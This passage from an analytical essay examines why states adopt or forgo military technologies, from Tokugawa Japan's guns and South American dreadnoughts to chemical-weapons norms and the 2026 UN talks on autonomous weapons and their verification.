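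### Perrin's story of Japan and its critics

Japanese lords copied the matchlock within two years of its arrival with Portuguese travellers in 1543. About 30 per cent of the army that invaded Korea in 1592 served in firearm units. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went without them for more than two hundred years.

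Writers who follow Perrin give political and cultural reasons for Japan's turn away from guns. A peasant with a gun could kill a trained samurai, which threatened the warriors' rank, and guns took the skill and beauty out of combat. The story appeals to people who hope that a society can decide to give up a dangerous technology. Dafoe also chose the Japanese case to test his theory.

*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) reports that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's claim since the 1980s because neither the facts nor the archives support it. In the sword hunt of 1588, for example, the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons. The first article of the order included firearms, but the second mentioned only long and short swords. Officials mainly wanted to stop peasants from carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior, and they let many peasants keep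 guns for hunting and for killing animals that ate the crops.

Villagers continued to own guns throughout the Tokugawa period. A survey of parts of the Kumamoto domain found that villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns, while warriors owned only 200. In 1745, the 955 households of the villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting. One estimate puts the number of guns in circulation across Japan at 150,000 to 200,000.

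Most of these were old guns that farmers used against boar and deer, so the village surveys are a poor measure of military strength. But warriors kept guns too. The lord of Mibu had to store 80 firearms for the shogunate in case of war. A Dutchman posted to Nagasaki in the early nineteenth century took five pages of his diary to describe the equipment of one marching party, which included many matchlocks with lit fuses. The shogunate also still needed guns for its own arsenals, and high officials displayed fine muskets in their homes, according to *Guns as Status Symbols*, from Japan's transport and tourism ministry.

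Perrin was right that the government restricted guns and that they stopped mattering much in war, but Japan had not renounced them a generation after its civil wars ended. In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama the only authorised centre of gun production, and it later paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not sell in secret. But other centres stayed open. Gunsmiths in the port of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, nearly forty years after the last great siege of the civil wars. Their output collapsed only towards 1700, to around 500 a year by one count and fewer than 50 by another.

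Japan kept its guns but did not improve them. Its soldiers still carried matchlocks in 1800, long after European infantry had adopted flintlocks with bayonets. This is good evidence that the technology stagnated for two centuries, but very little evidence that Japan gave it up.

### How unification removed the rival

In the sixteenth century, Japan's warlords faced security competition much like that between states, so they bought guns as fast as smiths could make them. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main enemies at Sekigahara in 1600 and destroyed the last of them at Osaka in 1615. After a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, Japan had no serious civil conflict until the shogunate's final years.

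The lords kept their domains and soldiers, but the shogun could now punish them. He made them spend long periods in Edo, his capital, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Traveling and keeping two households used up money that might have paid for an army. He also limited their fortifications and their access to weapons. Abroad, he had ended the attempt to conquer Korea, and no European power of the seventeenth century could send an army to Japan.

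Unification reduced gunmaking in two ways. A lord who no longer expected his neighbour to attack had less use for better guns, so *q* fell. The shogun also had a new reason to keep guns from everyone else, because a well-armed lord might overthrow him. That fear led to the restrictions of 1607, which the peace made possible and which also helped the Tokugawa maintain it. The decline in gunmaking therefore does not show the effect of greater security alone.

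The Japanese case gives little reason to hope that rival states could agree to restrain themselves, because one lord defeated the others and then imposed restraint on them.

### Measuring a threat without looking at the weapons

A defender of the forcing argument can say that China and Japan stopped improving their guns because nobody threatened them, but this explains nothing without independent evidence that they were not threatened. The adoption condition is one inequality with six quantities, so a historian who is free to choose *q* can make it fit any outcome, by inferring that a state felt threatened if it bought muskets and safe if it didn't.

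To avoid circular reasoning, we have to measure the threat with evidence that does not depend on whether the state bought the weapon. Such evidence includes wars on the state's own territory in the preceding decades, the strength of its rivals, whether their forces could reach it, and what its officials wrote about the danger before they made any decision. Military budgets are a poor measure because they are partly the response that the theory is meant to explain.

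All of these measures have faults. A well-armed state may fight few wars because it frightens others off, so a count of wars can understate its danger. Officials exaggerate threats to get money. Even so, a rough comparison is possible:

| Period | Threat, judged from wars and rivals | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1450–1520 | Fewer wars, but dangerous nomads in the north | Many in use, little improvement |
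| China, 1520–1683 | Pirates, Japanese, Manchus, Dutch, civil wars | Repeated adoption of foreign types |
| China, 1760–1839 | Distant wars and internal revolts; British power growing after 1800 | Little change |
| Japan, 1543–1615 | Civil war, then war in Korea | Rapid mass adoption |
| Japan, 1640–1800 | No foreign war, no serious civil war | Matchlocks kept, little improvement |

The pattern mostly fits the idea that rivalry speeds up adoption. Comparisons over time within China or Japan are stronger evidence than comparisons between the two, because much else about each country stayed the same. The worst fit is China between 1450 and 1520, when it neglected guns although the Mongols were plainly dangerous. Chase can explain this by arguing that guns added little against nomads. His explanation is fair only because his evidence comes from how nomads lived and fought, not from China's neglect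 of guns. Evidence for *a*, like evidence for *q*, must also be independent of whether a state adopted the technology.

Neither Ming China nor Tokugawa Japan refutes the stronger claim that rivalry makes adoption unavoidable, because neither refused a useful weapon under severe and lasting rivalry. Tokugawa Japan had no such rivalry for most of its history, and the Ming did not refuse better guns when they encountered them. If the Ming had refused muskets and cannon while the Manchus were using both, and had still held them off for a century, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

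The two cases limit the claim. A large state with no capable enemy in reach can neglect a weapon for a century or two without harm. How long it can do so depends on its rivals as much as on itself, because their reach can grow. The ocean kept European armies away from Japan in 1700, but it offered little protection once Britain had sent steamships up China's rivers.

Some Japanese officials recognized the Western military threat before any foreign fleet had threatened Edo, and their writings are evidence of that threat that doesn't have to be inferred from the adoption of weapons. In 1840, after news of the Opium War had reached Nagasaki, a local official named Takashima Shūhan petitioned the shogunate to adopt Western gunnery. The next year he drilled troops with European guns and commands on a field outside Edo, and the government bought his cannon. His enemies had him arrested in 1842.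 The shogunate released him in 1853, after Perry's ships had arrived.

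## Prestige and legitimacy as reasons to buy weapons

Between 1906 and 1911 Brazil, Argentina and Chile ordered battleships as powerful as any in the world, although no two of them had fought each other since the 1850s. Cases like this support a competing explanation for the spread of weapons, that states buy advanced weapons because people expect a modern state to have them or because owning them raises a state's rank. In the adoption condition these gains make up *r*. If *r* is often large, fear of rivals explains less of the spread of weapons than it seems to.

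### Rank, legitimacy and the model army

*r* includes three different gains. Prestige abroad is the rank that other governments grant a state. Legitimacy at home is the belief among its own people that the government deserves to rule, which a parade of new tanks may strengthen. A government may also copy a worldwide model of what a proper army looks like, in which case its officials may never ask what the weapon will gain them, just as new countries adopt flags without asking what they will gain.

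These motives should lead to different patterns of buying. A weapon gives a state rank only while few others have it, so states seeking rank should want it less as it spreads. States that copy a standard model of an army should feel more pressure to do so as more states conform to it. A government that wants legitimacy at home should care most about what its own citizens see, and should buy or test weapons when its support is low.

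### Supersonic jets and armoured carriers

The sociologists Eyre and Suchman (1996) compare weapons to flags in *Status, Norms, and the Proliferation of Conventional Weapons*. They mention Namibia, which created an army of little more than a thousand soldiers at independence. The army could not have stopped South Africa or the armed factions in Angola, but it marked Namibia as a state.

To test the idea, they counted the weapons held in 1970, 1980 and 1990 by states that had become independent since 1957, leaving out the smallest. They treated supersonic aircraft as highly symbolic, and propeller aircraft and armoured personnel carriers as ordinary tools. If they were right, a state's stock of supersonic aircraft should depend mainly on its ties to the rest of the world, measured by its memberships in intergovernmental organisations. Its stock of ordinary weapons should depend on military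 need, measured by the number of neighbouring countries and the share of its independent history spent at war.

None of the variables predicted the 1970 stocks, when most of the 38 states in the sample were under ten years old and still had the light forces their colonisers had left them. In 1980 and 1990, years at war predicted the stocks of all three weapons, including jets. Memberships did too, except for propeller aircraft in 1980. Neither the number of neighbours nor having a military officer as head of government or state predicted stocks in any year.

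The expected contrast mostly failed to appear. States with more memberships had more jets and more armoured carriers, and so did states with more experience of war. Eyre and Suchman suggest that any part of a modern military may be symbolic for a new state, though they acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how symbolic a weapon was. Their suggestion may be right, but if so, comparing jets with armoured carriers cannot separate symbols from tools as intended.

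Another problem is that the predictors include income per person but not population, and large countries tend to join more organisations and own more of every weapon. The weapons a government displayed also depended partly on what its patron would provide. In 1980 the average state aligned with the Soviet Union had about 12 more supersonic aircraft and 100 more armoured carriers than other states.

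Some of their examples are more persuasive than the regressions. Many poor countries kept a single squadron of four or five advanced jets, too few to matter in most wars but enough to put on display. Other examples could also have a military explanation. The F-20, a cheap and reliable American fighter designed for export, found no buyers, which they attribute to the US Air Force's decision not to fly it. But an air force that cared only about fighting would also prefer an aircraft the Americans used, because the manufacturer would keep making spare parts for it.

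In *The very model of the major modern military*, Eyre (1997) extended the argument from weapons to forms of organisation, such as an independent air force. He concluded that modern militaries spread through the same processes as welfare systems and national science boards. This is a claim about imitation, so it best explains the adoption of practices that are already common.

### Conspicuous weapons

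In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), the political scientist Lilach Gilady argues that states can seek rank through conspicuous consumption, the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for buying expensive things to show that one can afford them. A high price is part of the appeal because it excludes poorer competitors. Aircraft carriers are one of her main examples. A carrier is vulnerable without a group of escorts, which few navies can supply, and its jets often cost more and do less than land-based versions.

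In *Boys and Their Toys*, Johnson and Shreve (2023) look for status-seeking in arms imports between 1965 and 1999. They count large ships, combat aircraft, tanks and air defence systems as status symbols, which they define as weapons that are expensive, conspicuous, exclusive and likely to attract other states' attention. They compare each state's rank in military power with its rank in the network of alliances, their measure of the recognition it receives. They expect a state that ranks much higher in power than in alliances to feel undervalued and buy more status symbols.

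They found that such states devoted a larger share of their arms imports to these weapons, after controlling for territorial threats and the risk of a coup. The effect was strongest in personal dictatorships, where a slight to the country is also a slight to the ruler and few people can stop him from responding.

A strong state with few allies also has a military reason to buy tanks and aircraft, since few others have promised to help it. Israel, which has had a powerful army and no formal defence pacts for most of its history, would look undervalued by this measure. Johnson and Shreve control for the strength of a state's allies, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Their example of Ethiopia and Eritrea also weakens their argument. They cite the two states' purchases of similar fighters in the late 1990s as a case of not wanting to be left behind by a neighbour, but the countries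 went to war in 1998 and used the aircraft against each other.

Drones appear to have spread more for security than for prestige. Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found in *Droning On* (2017) that territorial disputes and terrorism made a state more likely to seek drones between 1994 and 2011. Most drones of that period were small, cheap surveillance aircraft, so a buyer had less prestige to gain from them than from a supersonic jet.

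### The South American dreadnoughts

Argentina and Chile had already been in a naval arms race over their border. They ended it in May 1902 with a treaty that limited their fleets, and both sold warships still under construction. Brazil had about three times Argentina's population but a weaker navy, which had declined since a naval revolt in 1893–94. In 1904 its legislature voted money for a new fleet that included three small battleships. After Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, Brazil changed the order to three dreadnoughts.

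The new fleet had a security purpose, since Brazil's coast was long and its neighbours' navies were stronger. But the threat had recently fallen. Arbitration had settled Brazil's main border dispute with Argentina in 1895, and the treaty of 1902 had stopped the growth of the two fleets that Brazil wanted to match. The small battleships of the 1904 plan would probably have matched them. The dreadnoughts also gave Brazil prestige. When the *Minas Geraes* entered service in 1910, France, Italy and Russia had no dreadnought of their own, and newspapers around the world wrote about Brazil as a naval power.

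Brazil also bought cruisers and destroyers to accompany the battleships, which a government interested only in display might not have done. It did much less to prepare its crews. In November 1910 sailors on both dreadnoughts mutinied against flogging, killed several officers and aimed their guns at Rio de Janeiro until the government gave in. When the *São Paulo* sailed to New York for a refit in 1918, most of its boilers failed on the way.

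Argentina's purchase is much easier to explain by fear. In 1908 its foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, proposed demanding one of Brazil's unfinished dreadnoughts and threatening force if Brazil refused. He lost his post when the plan leaked, but at the end of that year the Argentine congress approved buying dreadnoughts. Argentina ordered two, each nearly 50 percent heavier than the *Minas Geraes*. They cancelled Brazil's advantage, although Brazil could not easily have used it against Buenos Aires, because most of the River Plate is too shallow for such large ships.

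Chile followed Argentina in ordering dreadnoughts, and its first, begun in 1911, carried 14-inch guns where its rivals' ships had 12-inch ones. Britain bought the ship in September 1914 for use in the First World War and did not return it until 1920. This tested how much security the ship would have added, because for about five years Argentina had two dreadnoughts and Chile had none. Argentina did not attack or extract any concession, most likely because neither country wanted a war.

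Brazil's third dreadnought added nothing to its security because Brazil never took delivery of it. Rubber income fell, relations with Argentina improved, and Brazil sold the unfinished ship to the Ottoman Empire at the end of 1913.

The adoption condition shows how prestige and fear can combine in such a race. Suppose that the stakes are 100, a dreadnought raises the chance of winning by 0.4 and costs 5, and the chance of war is 0.05. The ship is then worth only 2 to Brazil for security, and Brazil buys it only because prestige adds another 4. If the purchase alarms Argentina enough to raise its estimate of the chance of war to 0.15, a dreadnought is worth 6 to Argentina for security alone, so it buys one even if it cares nothing for prestige. A historian who studied only one of the two countries would see the race as either vanity or forced adoption and miss the other cause.

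### Sagan's three models of nuclear acquisition

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) describes three models. In the security model, which many analysts assume is correct, states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious threat that they cannot meet in another way. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, leaders seek or renounce the bomb because of what that choice shows about their country's identity.

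India fits the domestic model best. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, but India did not start a crash programme. The prime minister opposed a bomb, while the head of the atomic energy commission lobbied for one. India did not test a device until May 1974, when Indira Gandhi's government faced a recession, riots and a rail strike. She made the decision with a few advisers and scientists. The defence minister learned of it about ten days before the test, and nobody asked the armed forces how they would use a bomb. Public support for Gandhi rose by a third in the following month.

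Sagan concedes that there is no firm evidence of Indira Gandhi's motives for India's 1974 nuclear test. The security model could draw some support from the United States' decision to send an aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal during India's 1971 war with Pakistan, but that would not explain why Gandhi left the military out of the decision to test.

France is his main case for prestige. Its government started secret nuclear weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which is the usual explanation for the French bomb. In that account, France's leaders learned that they needed their own bomb when American and Soviet pressure forced them to withdraw from Egypt. But Britain already had the bomb, and it had to withdraw too. President Charles de Gaulle later told a strategist who had sent him a book on nuclear doctrine that the only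 important question was whether France would remain France.

Sagan adds that West Germany, Italy, Sweden and others faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build a bomb. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons, and Sweden worked seriously towards a bomb before giving up. The dates of the French decisions are better evidence, but they rule out only Suez as the cause, not fear of the Soviet Union, which France had felt for years before Suez.

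### Tests for telling the motives apart

If a state buys a weapon but neglects spare parts, training and doctrine (a plan for using the weapon in war), this suggests it wanted the weapon for display, since a jet can be shown off without a qualified pilot. But poor or disorganised states neglect these things too, even when they are frightened. China, for example, had too few explosive shells for its ironclads.

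Another test is whether the purchase followed a rise in danger, or a forecast of one that officials wrote down at the time, as a security purchase should. Researchers should also be able to find out whether the government chose a more visible weapon over a more effective one at a similar price. In the early 1960s Pakistan wanted the American F-104, a gleaming fighter. Johnson and Shreve quote the US ambassador to India, who described it as "extremely costly, hard to fly, and prone to accidents."

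The tests can conflict, as they do for South Africa's nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk said in 1993 that his country had built them to deter a Soviet threat, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. According to Sagan, however, research had begun in 1971, and the prime minister approved the first explosive devices in 1974. This timing counts against the security motive, unless South African leaders foresaw trouble when a revolution in Portugal that April doomed the Portuguese colonies neighbouring South Africa. Nobody consulted the military, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry, which also counts against the security motive.

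South Africa kept its bombs secret until after it had dismantled them, so they could not impress foreign governments or voters, even though the programme looks like a search for prestige by these two tests. Sagan attributes the programme to the nuclear and mining industries, which wanted explosives for mining and a better standing among foreign scientists. In the adoption condition, *h* was negative because the people with influence expected to gain from the technology. The state arms company took over the work in 1978 and had the device redesigned, which suggests that a military purpose came later. A purchase that fails the tests for security may therefore have nothing to do with national prestige.

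### Whether prestige is a form of security

Realists can reply that prestige is useful because it deters. A state with a reputation for strength may have to fight less often and find allies more easily. Pakistan eventually got its F-104s, and the deal helped strengthen its alliance with the United States. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* makes a related argument against Sagan, that security considerations underlie many of the norms and domestic pressures he describes.

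Realists can make this reply testable by specifying whose behaviour the weapon should change. Prestige that deters should lower *q*, so rivals should start fewer disputes with the buyer, or back down more often, than they do with similar states that did not buy. We would also expect the buyer to make sure the weapon works, at least where its rivals have competent spies, because an enemy who knows that the jets have no pilots has little reason to fear them. If realists instead count any rise in rank as a gain in security, no purchase could be evidence against their view.

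Brazil's dreadnoughts do not support the realist reply that weapons bought for prestige also bring security. Argentina's foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, responded with a threat, and Argentina bought two larger ships. Germany built its battle fleet before 1914 partly for status. The fleet did make Britain treat Germany as a great naval power, but it also helped push Britain towards France and Russia. Nuclear weapons seem to fit the realist argument better, since even a crude bomb may deter an attack if the enemy believes in it.

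### Why prestige spreads useless weapons too

War gives states some information, though unreliable, about which weapons work, but a weapon's prestige depends on whether people admire it. Suppose a government can afford only one of two weapons, each costing 5. A coastal missile battery is worth 7 for security and nothing for prestige, while a carrier is worth 1 for security and 8 for prestige. The government buys the carrier because its total value is 9 rather than 7. Its neighbours may then want carriers too, because the region's leading state has one.

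Prestige can also spread useful weapons, because the most admired armies usually belong to states that have won wars. Chile, Argentina and Brazil got working conscript armies by copying such states, though admiration may not have been their main motive. But a weapon that suits a great power may not suit its imitators. Indonesia, an archipelago, has bought tanks even though much of its ground is unsuitable for them.

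A useless weapon bought for prestige can survive as long as nobody has to fight with it. Mamluk horsemen likewise had reasons of honour to value their cavalry after its military advantage had shrunk, until the Ottomans defeated them. Europe's kings wasted less on useless weapons in their pursuit of glory, because they sought it in battle, where bad weapons led to defeat.

A weapon's prestige can change even when its military capability does not. In the 1960s, a nuclear test could make a country look like a great power. By 1991, when Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons, the countries that had most recently sought the bomb included Iraq and North Korea. Many Ukrainian officials argued that giving the weapons up would do more for their country's standing than keeping them.

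## Agreements and norms that hold adoption back

States sometimes agree not to adopt a weapon that each could use. In the two-state game set out earlier, each state gains 5 by adopting, whether or not the other does, so both adopt and end up worse off than if neither had. A promise not to adopt doesn't change that gain, so a lasting agreement has to change one of the terms in the adoption condition.

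### What an agreement can change

Verification and reciprocity work on *a*, the advantage. Suppose that two states promise to hold back, and that each has a probability *p* of discovering the other's cheating early enough to acquire the weapon itself before a war. A state that cheats in secret can expect 30. If its rival finds out, both end up armed and it can expect 20. Its gain from cheating is therefore

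(1 − *p*)·*q*·*a*·*V* − *k*.

With the earlier numbers, cheating is no longer worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.5. If the chance of war rises from 0.5 to 0.9, *p* has to exceed 0.72 to deter cheating, so states need better inspection when war is more likely and they trust each other least.

Stigma lowers *r*, because a weapon that disgusts voters and allies brings its owner negative prestige. A stigma worth more than 5 would stop both states in the example. Sanctions raise *k*, and officers' fear of prosecution raises *h*. But these amounts are fixed, while the weapon's benefit grows with the danger. A norm that holds when the danger is low may therefore fail when it is high, unless *a* is so small or short-lived that even a threatened state gains little by breaking the norm.

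### Gas and submarines in the world wars

In 1899 the European powers agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, but Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in April 1915. The advantage was brief, as Allied soldiers had crude masks within days and Britain used chlorine itself at Loos that September. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war, roughly 1 percent of military deaths.

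The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war but not its manufacture, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate. The main powers had gas stockpiles when the Second World War began or soon built them, but largely withheld them on European battlefields. Germany did not use its nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, even as it was being destroyed in 1945. Its leaders feared gas attacks on German cities, and some of them wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too.

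Fear of retaliation also explains the exceptions, in which states used gas on victims who could not reply in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used it in China. Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas on a vast scale. Fear of retaliation explains less about the Pacific, where the United States never used gas on Japanese garrisons that had little means of retaliating. Stigma probably mattered there, but it would not have been enough everywhere, since British commanders planned in 1940 to spray mustard gas on any German troops who landed in Britain.

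In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with submarine warfare and the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Before the war, the major navies had accepted a rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first securing the safety of the crews. Germany abandoned the rule within months of the war's start, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. Legro attributes the greater restraint on gas mainly to military culture, since most armies regarded gas as alien to their way of fighting. The difference in military advantage could also explain it. Submarines lost most of their value if they surfaced to give a warning, whereas gas slowed the attacker's own advance and masks reduced its effect.

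### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, so it gave up little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned development and possession but provided for no inspections, so there was very little chance of detecting a violation. The Soviet Union signed the convention and expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

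In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992. The United States did not respond to its suspicions by rebuilding its own arsenal, because it did not want the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention did little to restrain the Soviet government, which wanted them.

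Blinding lasers are the usual example of a weapon successfully banned before armies adopted it. In 1995 states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already marketing one, and the Pentagon had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes. The ban has held, but it has had only a mild test because no army has needed such a weapon to survive. Armies can also disable soldiers with bullets, and the protocol still allows laser rangefinders and target markers.

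### Landmines and nuclear weapons under threat

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines has lost members that feel threatened by Russia. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five members bordering Russia withdrew: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. In March 2025, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's government also cited the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war leave.

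For mines, only *q* had changed, and perhaps *a*, because the fighting in Ukraine had shown how much minefields slow an attack. Russia had never accepted the ban, so its neighbours did not risk losing any Russian restraint by leaving. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. Its border with Russia is short and remote, but its decision still shows that the threat alone did not determine whether a country left.

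Nuclear weapons are the strongest counterexample to the claim that a large advantage makes adoption unavoidable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Korea and Taiwan both faced enemies who claimed their territory, and they started nuclear weapons programmes but gave them up under American pressure. An ally with nuclear weapons lowers *a*, because its arsenal already deters part of the threat, and raises *k* when it warns that it may withdraw protection.

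Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons also accept international inspection of their nuclear material, which gives neighbours some assurance. The treaty is under strain, and its 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Some states have gone without nuclear weapons even under severe threat, but often when a powerful ally helped protect them. Their restraint is much weaker evidence that states will go without a decisive weapon when they have no substitute.

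### The positions on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. Russia and the United States argue that existing law suffices (Al-Monitor, 2026) and prefer national guidelines to binding international rules (The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). Lex International, a group that funds advocacy on the issue, also counts India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

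China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle, but its 2022 proposal would ban only those that are at once lethal, indiscriminate, impossible to stop once launched, free of human control throughout and able to extend their own functions by learning. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting the ban.

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but they are not binding. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 (Computer Weekly, 2023). The number was 161 in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October 2026 it was 163. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea cast the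 five votes against (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Small changes in these totals mean little, because they depend partly on which states are present. When the full Assembly confirmed the 2024 resolution, five more states voted yes than in the earlier vote, for a total of 166, up from 152 the year before, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolutions' demands have changed more than their vote totals. The 2023 resolution expressed concern and called for action, while the 2026 resolution called for negotiations. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but had moved to opposing them by 2026.

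Restraint is further off than a vote of 163 to 5 suggests. Most of the 163 states in favor have no prospect of leading in these weapons and would give up little under a ban. The opponents include two of the states whose adoption of the weapons would most alarm others.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

On 5 September 2026, after three years of work, the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) agreed on a non-binding text. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) had provisionally described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The final version drops the words about integration and adds that the engagement must result in loss of life. Read literally, it might no longer cover a machine that attacks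 only unmanned radars.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari examines the new wording. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. The final text covers components merely "operating together" and capable of these tasks, so Sari thinks it could include sensors that are not weapons. In that case, nobody could say in advance exactly which combination makes up the weapon.

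States also disagree about what a human must do. Türkiye joined the consensus but said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control at every phase. An operator who approves a search area might satisfy that reading even if the machine later selects the targets itself.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. But by then 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, supported negotiating a binding treaty.

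### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, but the proposal failed. After an all-night session, the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

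The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, blames Russia for the lack of a stronger outcome. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* reports that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, so Russia's consent might not have been enough.

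Russia has reasons to keep the subject within the convention, where it has a veto. It objected that the General Assembly's resolution would undermine the work done there, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. They would probably get stronger rules but lose the participation of the main military powers. Such a treaty could stigmatize the weapons, but members next to a hostile non-member would be in the position that Finland and Poland found intolerable.

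The convention's success in restricting blinding lasers is weak evidence that it can restrict autonomous weapons. Armies expected little from those lasers, but several already use or are testing weapons with some autonomy and expect a great deal from them.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side watched the other crush, burn or blow up its missiles, and posted inspectors at the gates of a missile factory to measure what came out. These checks worked because a missile is large, takes a specialised plant to build, and has a range that its owner cannot change quickly.

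A limit on autonomous drones is hard to verify, because a drone that asks an operator to confirm each target can look identical to one that does not. The difference may be a few lines of code, which the owner can change in minutes and copy to thousands of aircraft. An inspector who reads the code in peacetime cannot know what the drones will run in a war, and reading it may also teach the inspector's government how to fool them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) identifies this as a general obstacle, because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. Civilian use makes verification harder still, since the cameras, chips and image-recognition software in a weapon also go into delivery drones and cars.

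Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both physicists, proposed a partial answer in 2013. For every attack, a state would record the sensor data and the operator's orders. It would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code calculated from it. If someone later challenged the attack, the state would hand over the record and inspectors would recalculate the code. If the record had been altered, the codes would not match. The method cannot reveal an attack that nobody recorded, or an operator who approved every target without looking. It also works only after an attack, when it may be too late for a rival to catch up.

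In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest that states regulate things they can observe, such as the size, payload or behaviour of the machines, or the computing power behind them. A limit on the number of armed drones would be easier to check than a limit on their autonomy, but it would also restrict human-controlled drones, which armies now value highly. Restrictions on computing power suit the largest AI systems because their data centres are hard to hide. Proposals to slow the development of frontier AI rely on this, but such restrictions would not catch a small program that recognises tanks.

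Software also makes cheating cheap once a state has the drones. If *k* in the earlier example falls from 5 to 1, each side needs a better than 90 percent chance of discovering the other's cheating in time, compared with 50 percent before.

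## How far states have adopted military AI and autonomous weapons

Because software is hard to inspect, nobody can count autonomous weapons the way observers once counted battleships. The public record consists mostly of officials' statements, manufacturers' claims and examinations of wreckage.

Armed forces use AI for four broad purposes: guiding weapons and choosing targets, helping commanders make decisions, conducting intelligence and cyber operations, and handling administration. Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can shoot down incoming missiles without an operator approving each shot, and Israel's Harpy drone has searched for radars since the 1990s. A missile over the sea and an active radar are easy to tell from their surroundings, but it is much harder to recognise a tank under trees or tell a soldier from a farmer,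 and few armies have let a machine do either alone.

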